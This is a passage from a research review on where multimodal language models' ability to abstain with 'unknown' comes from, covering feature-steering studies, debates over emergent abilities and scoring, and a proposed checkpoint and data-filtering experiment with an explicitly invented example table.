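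In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models' behaviour changed with the threshold. By contrast, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that the frontier models they tested didn't adjust their abstention sensibly when the penalty for a wrong answer changed. The two results may be compatible, because a model given only a penalty has to work out the right threshold before it can apply it.

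It is also unclear whether the signal estimates correctness. Kumaran and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in words, and these ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for the output probabilities. Yet the ratings were worse than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), concludes that such ratings mostly reflect how ready a model is to commit to an answer. A model can be ready to commit for bad reasons, including training that rewarded guessing.

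### A feature that existed before post-training

All the models in these experiments had already been post-trained, so the results can show that a signal exists but not when the models learned it. *Dr. No* and He and Chen both use "base model" to mean a model before their own changes, so their results are easy to mistake for evidence about pretraining.

Calibration measured before instruction tuning shows that a signal already exists, but not that it is connected to later abstention. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) connected the two in text-only models by finding features in the base version of Gemma 2 and then changing those features in its chat version.

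They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature of sparse autoencoders trained on the base model by the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known ones. A feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it would respond to unfamiliar names in general.

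In the 2-billion-parameter model, the chosen feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the one for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were more active on these songs, and those for known entities were less active.

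They then asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised its refusal rate to almost 100%, and could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they could have disrupted the model in other ways. But they also tested random features at the same strength for comparison, and refusals fell greatly when they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to the "unknown" direction.

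This is stronger evidence for pretraining than a probe on a tuned model, because the feature must have existed before the chat training began. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the chat training reused an existing mechanism. They also found that strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the entity's name in later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. Some of the refusals may therefore have occurred because the model failed to retrieve anything.

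Gemma's developers trained the chat model partly on examples that encourage refusal, so post-training probably supplied much of its abstention policy. The result therefore doesn't show that pretraining taught Gemma to abstain. The questions also contained no instruction to abstain, so the experiment tested trained refusal rather than zero-shot abstention. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

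The result also concerns missing knowledge about names in text. A feature that detects an unfamiliar name may not respond to a blurred photograph, even if the model gives the same reply in both cases.

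## How to test where the ability comes from

When Wang and Nalisnick first described zero-shot abstention, they wrote that it "emerges" without additional training. Language model researchers use "emerge" in at least two senses, and each needs to be tested with a different experiment.

### What "emergent" has meant

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply at some size, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. A common example is three-digit addition, for which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of text-only models, quote accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

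The survey also gives a looser meaning, which covers anything a model learns implicitly while learning to predict the next token. Under this meaning, the model's size doesn't matter, as long as nobody made the ability a training target. Wang and Nalisnick's sentence is closer to this meaning.

Two of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list are close to what zero-shot abstention requires. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at 68 billion. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, asking a model whether its own answer was true predicted correctness better than the probabilities of the options did only at the largest size, 52 billion parameters.

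These thresholds are a poor guide to newer models. Wei and colleagues warn that better data can lower the size at which an ability appears, and note that other researchers soon got smaller models to follow instructions. In Wang and Nalisnick's first anomaly test, even Qwen2.5 3B rejected most of the anomalies. To show that abstention is emergent in the first sense, someone would have to find smaller models in the same family that can't abstain.

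### Sudden jumps and smooth scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer counts only if all five of its tokens are right, and the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with model size, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a right answer is the fifth power of these numbers, or 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. These scores alone would make it look as if the smallest models almost entirely lacked the ability and larger ones gained it quickly.

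Small test sets can also hide a weak ability, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Replacing multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, made the sudden jumps in performance disappear for the LaMDA family of models.

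Abstention is easy to mismeasure in the same way. Suppose a model always gives its most probable reply, and its only possible replies to a blurred photograph are "unknown" and "frog". Over five checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the probability of "unknown" rises from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The model answers "frog" at the first four checkpoints and abstains at the fifth. A researcher who recorded only the replies would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly between the last two checkpoints.

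Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of text-only models on two multiple-choice exams. Performance improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements taken inside small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, a threshold that no change of metric could remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric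 explains some reported cases but not all.

Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size, which suits a comparison between checkpoints of one model. But equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues gave two versions of Llama 2 7B further training in a new language. The two versions reached almost the same loss on that language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. Abstention therefore needs to be measured directly at each checkpoint.

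The metric objection doesn't settle where an ability comes from. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the objection applies to the claim that abilities appear unpredictably. Abstention could improve smoothly and still come entirely from pretraining, or it could jump suddenly because of instruction tuning.

### Is it in-context learning?

Another objection is that many emergent abilities are really in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of text-only models on 22 tasks without worked examples. The models did only slightly better than chance on all but two tasks, one of which relied on memory and the other on grammar.

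Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds, given how well newer models perform. But the models they cite were all post-trained, so the high scores don't show what pretraining alone contributes.

Zero-shot abstention uses no worked examples, so in-context learning from examples can't explain it. Lu and colleagues' argument does suggest, though, that a base model might fail with only an instruction and succeed with examples. OpenFlamingo's results on *UNK-VQA* roughly followed this pattern, although the model may simply have learned to write "unanswerable" every time. A good test should therefore include a prompt with examples of both answering and abstaining, and should score answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

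### The same model at several stages

The basic experiment compares one model with itself at different points in training:

1. Save the model after image-text pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after any preference training or reinforcement learning. If possible, save several checkpoints within each stage.
2. Pair each question with two photographs, one that answers it and one that doesn't. "What number is on the bus?" could go with a sharp photograph and with one where a tree hides the number. Have several people confirm which is which.
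3. Ask each question with and without a sentence that permits the reply "unknown". As a control, also try an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.
4. Measure the model's uncertainty in a way that doesn't depend on its following an instruction, for example from the probability of its best answer or with a probe.

The score for each combination of checkpoint and prompt is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, minus the percentage of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model scores zero if it abstains on every question or on none.

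The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Permission to abstain | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Base | yes | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Tuned | no | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| Tuned | yes | 70% | 10% | 60 |

Permission adds 5 points to the base model's score and 50 to the tuned model's, a difference of 45 points. Comparing gains instead of final scores excludes the 10-point lead the tuned model already had without permission.

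The metric objection also applies to this number. The odds of abstaining are the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering. Permission to abstain multiplies the base model's odds by about 5.4 on unanswerable questions and 2.6 on answerable ones, so its effect is 2.1 times as large where abstaining is right. For the tuned model, the multipliers are 17.1 and 5.4, so the effect is 3.1 times as large. The tuned model still has the higher ratio, but the difference between the models is much smaller than the tenfold difference in points. It would be sensible to report both measures.

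### Why the 45 points need a second measurement

The base model might have gained only 5 points because it couldn't tell a readable bus number from a hidden one. Or it might have told them apart perfectly but treated the instruction as text to continue, perhaps by writing another question. The replies would look much the same in both cases.

The separate measure of uncertainty tests whether the signal existed before tuning. It is the share of pairs in which the model gives its best answer a higher probability for the answerable photograph than for the other one. Guessing would score 50%. If the tuned model scores 87% and the base model 85%, the signal was almost fully present before tuning, and most of the 45 points must come from learning to use it. If the base model instead scores 52%, tuning created the signal, or at least made it show up in the model's probabilities.

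A second check is to give the base model a conditional instruction unrelated to uncertainty, such as "reply 'indoors' if you can see a ceiling". If it also fails to follow that instruction, its failure to say "unknown" is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability to abstain.

A probe may detect a signal that does not show in the output probabilities. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, compared two ways of reading answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions from a multimodal model's layers. A simple probe roughly matched the full model's accuracy by around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5 7B and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B. The other method, the logit lens from the logic-puzzle study, reached similar accuracy only in later layers, so the answer was evidently present several layers before the models turned it into a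 word.

To check whether the probe is only detecting blur, the experimenter could train a second probe on the image encoder's output. If the second probe does just as well, the language model may only be passing on information about the blur, without relating it to the question. It would also help to train the original probe on one kind of missing evidence and test it on another, since the signal He and Chen found hardly carried over to other benchmarks.

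Each checkpoint also needs its own probe. Palacios and colleagues compared a model's activations for a picture with its activations for a caption describing it. Visual instruction tuning made the two much more similar, mainly in the middle layers. A probe trained on the tuned model could therefore fail on the base model even if both models contain the same information, because they may represent it differently.

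That result also raises the possibility that both views are partly right. Text pretraining might give the language model a signal for missing information, and visual instruction tuning might then link images to that signal. Replacing each photograph with a written description would test this. If the base model is uncertain when given a description in which a tree hides the bus number, but confident when given the photograph, it has the signal but does not connect it to images.

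### Retraining without examples of abstention

Comparing checkpoints shows that something changed during instruction tuning, but not which examples were responsible. Finding out requires repeating the tuning with the abstention examples removed. The experimenter would need to:

1. Search the instruction data for refusals, replies such as "the picture doesn't show that", and questions where "none of the above" is correct. Check a sample by hand to estimate how many the search missed.
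2. Replace them with answerable examples of similar length and format, so that the model gets as much practice at following instructions as before.
3. Retrain from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings. For comparison, also train on the complete data, and on data with the same number of randomly chosen answerable examples replaced.
4. Put some abstention examples back, for instance until they make up 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the data, and retrain each time.

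Some examples, such as questions about whether an object is present, are hard to classify because answering "no" is close to abstaining. If the experimenter keeps them, good abstention after filtering could still come from them, but removing them may make the model worse at recognising objects.

It is important to restore the examples in several amounts because a small amount of data can have a large effect or none. In Zhang's work, a few hundred unanswerable questions were enough to have a large effect. But Berti and colleagues describe a text-only experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model memorized almost none of the facts in them, even after thousands of repetitions.

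### Models that make this possible

This experiment requires public instruction data, which rules out most models. Palacios and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B, choosing them partly because their training code and data are public. The training step counts in the table are calculated from the amount of data and the batch size (the number of examples the model sees at each step).

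| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
| Main image-text training before instruction tuning | 558,000 pairs, connecting module only | 85 million pairs, all parts |
| Instruction examples in the retraining | 665,000 | 780,000 |
| Batch size | 128 | 224 |
| Training steps | about 5,200 | about 3,500 |
| Hardware | four H100 GPUs | four H100 GPUs |

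The cleanest test would be to run LLaVA's recipe on a raw base model and filter examples of declining to answer out of both the text and the visual instructions. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, is already instruction-tuned, so filtering only the visual data would not remove whatever Vicuna had learned about declining questions. Qwen3 comes in pretrained and post-trained versions, and an experimenter would need to check which one the 4B model uses. InternVL2-8B has a public checkpoint labelled "Pretrain", but its language model is a chat model.

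The full experiment would take 18 training runs, with three from different random starting points on each of six versions of the data (complete, filtered, randomly reduced and three with examples restored). A university group with access to four H100s could do this, though the price depends on how long each run takes. Palacios and colleagues cut training time by 14% for LLaVA and 24% for OneVision by training only the middle layers of the language model, with almost no loss of performance on average. Their method would be useful for a pilot, but the full experiment should train every layer because nobody knows which layers matter for learning to abstain.

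Three runs per version may be too few if the results vary a lot. In experiments described in the same survey, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained many models of the same size that differed only in their random starting point. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some models had it and others didn't, with few in between. If that happens with abstention, averaging three runs could be quite misleading, so the experimenter should report each run separately.

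To test what pretraining contributes, the experimenter would give identical instruction tuning to versions of a model with different pretraining. Filtering the instruction data doesn't test this. With OneVision, one version could be pretrained on all 85 million image-text pairs, another on a tenth of them, and a third could go through only the stage that trains the connecting module. Filtering abstention out of the pretraining data as well would take much more work, because there are over 100 times as many examples as in the instruction data.

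### Guarding against shortcuts and blanket refusal

Using the same question with both photographs prevents the question's wording from revealing whether to abstain, but the photographs may still differ in irrelevant ways. If every unanswerable photograph is blurred, a model can succeed by abstaining whenever it sees blur. The test should therefore pair some blurred photographs with questions that are still answerable, such as what colour the bus is. Probes that see only the question or only the image, like those He and Chen used to audit VAD-R, would show whether shortcuts remain.

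With open training data, researchers can also search for test images the model has already seen. LLaVA may have seen some, because its instruction data include detailed descriptions of photographs from COCO, a large public collection also used in test sets such as VQAv2 and COCO-QA. New photographs are safer, but they are still worth checking against the training data for near-duplicates.

The difference between abstention rates penalizes blanket refusal, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct. MM-UPD's main score, dual accuracy, does both by counting a pair of questions only if the model answers the answerable one correctly and abstains on the unanswerable one. Suppose the tuned model in the invented example, which abstains on 70% of the unanswerable questions, answers 80% of the answerable ones correctly. Its dual accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending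 on how often it fails both questions in a pair.

Results from Palacios and colleagues show that grouped scoring can keep models from scoring well through shortcuts. When they withheld the images, seven models still scored 64% to 74% on ScienceQA, an ordinary set of multiple-choice questions. On NaturalBench, which scores questions about paired photographs as a group, the same models scored 0.0% or 0.1% without the images and 14% to 29% with them.

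### Confidence when the evidence gets worse

Dual accuracy measures a model only at its existing level of caution, while a risk-coverage curve shows how it performs at every level. The experimenter accepts only answers with confidence above a threshold and plots the share of questions answered (coverage) against the share of those answers that are wrong (risk) as the threshold changes. Since this requires only a confidence score, it works for base models as well as tuned ones.

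Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, used these curves to test what happens when a model gets less evidence. He asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a post-trained commercial model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. The model stated its confidence in each answer.

With all the frames and no threshold, 23.6% of the model's answers were wrong. With a threshold of 0.71, it answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong. With 6 frames and the same threshold, it answered 53.7% and got 9.3% of those wrong.

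Average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, even though two-thirds of the frames were removed. Ortiz's conclusion that the model doesn't know when it doesn't know seems too harsh. Frames from the same video often show much the same thing, and with no threshold the error rate rose by only about four points, so a large drop in confidence wasn't warranted. A useful uncertainty signal should let the model keep the same error rate by answering fewer questions.

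Ortiz's results for output probabilities support him better. In a separate test, the model replied with a single letter, and Ortiz recorded the probability of its preferred option. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy almost doubled, from 4.7 to 8.8 points. With 300 questions, some of this could be chance, but the second half of the videos gave a similar gap of 8.5 points.

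The same method would suit the checkpoint experiment if people also labeled which questions they could still answer after the evidence was reduced. A good signal would fall sharply on the questions that had become unanswerable and stay about the same on the others. An average over all 300 questions can't show whether it does.

### Which results would favour which view

Two measurements provide most of the evidence. One is how well the base model's probabilities or activations separate answerable from unanswerable pairs when the prompt doesn't mention uncertainty. The other is how much a model instruction-tuned without abstention examples still improves when the prompt allows it to abstain.

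| Signal in the base model | Gain from permission after filtered tuning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | Pretraining supplies the signal, and the instruction sets the policy |
| Strong | Small | Pretraining supplies the signal, and abstention examples teach the policy |
| Weak | Small | Post-training supplies both, if restoring the examples brings both back |
| Weak | Large | Ordinary instruction tuning supplies the signal, or the instruction itself prompts the model to compute it |

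The result in the first row would support the pretraining view most strongly, but it would also fit the weaker form of the instruction view. The strong form requires the result in the last row. It also requires that, after filtered tuning, the signal be near chance when the prompt doesn't mention uncertainty and strong when it does. If the signal were strong under both prompts, ordinary instruction tuning would be the better explanation.

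A small gain after filtering would favour the post-training view only if the model still followed unrelated conditional instructions. Otherwise, the filtering may have damaged instruction following in general.

Galaxies would make a good second test, since Wang and Nalisnick's models failed on them. An experimenter could add captioned galaxy photographs to the image-text pretraining, leave the instruction data unchanged, and see whether the tuned model starts to abstain on the pictures that volunteers disagreed about. If it did, the extra pretraining would have to be the cause. If it learned to classify the clear galaxies well but still didn't abstain on the disputed ones, Wang and Nalisnick's explanation that the models know too little about galaxies would be doubtful.
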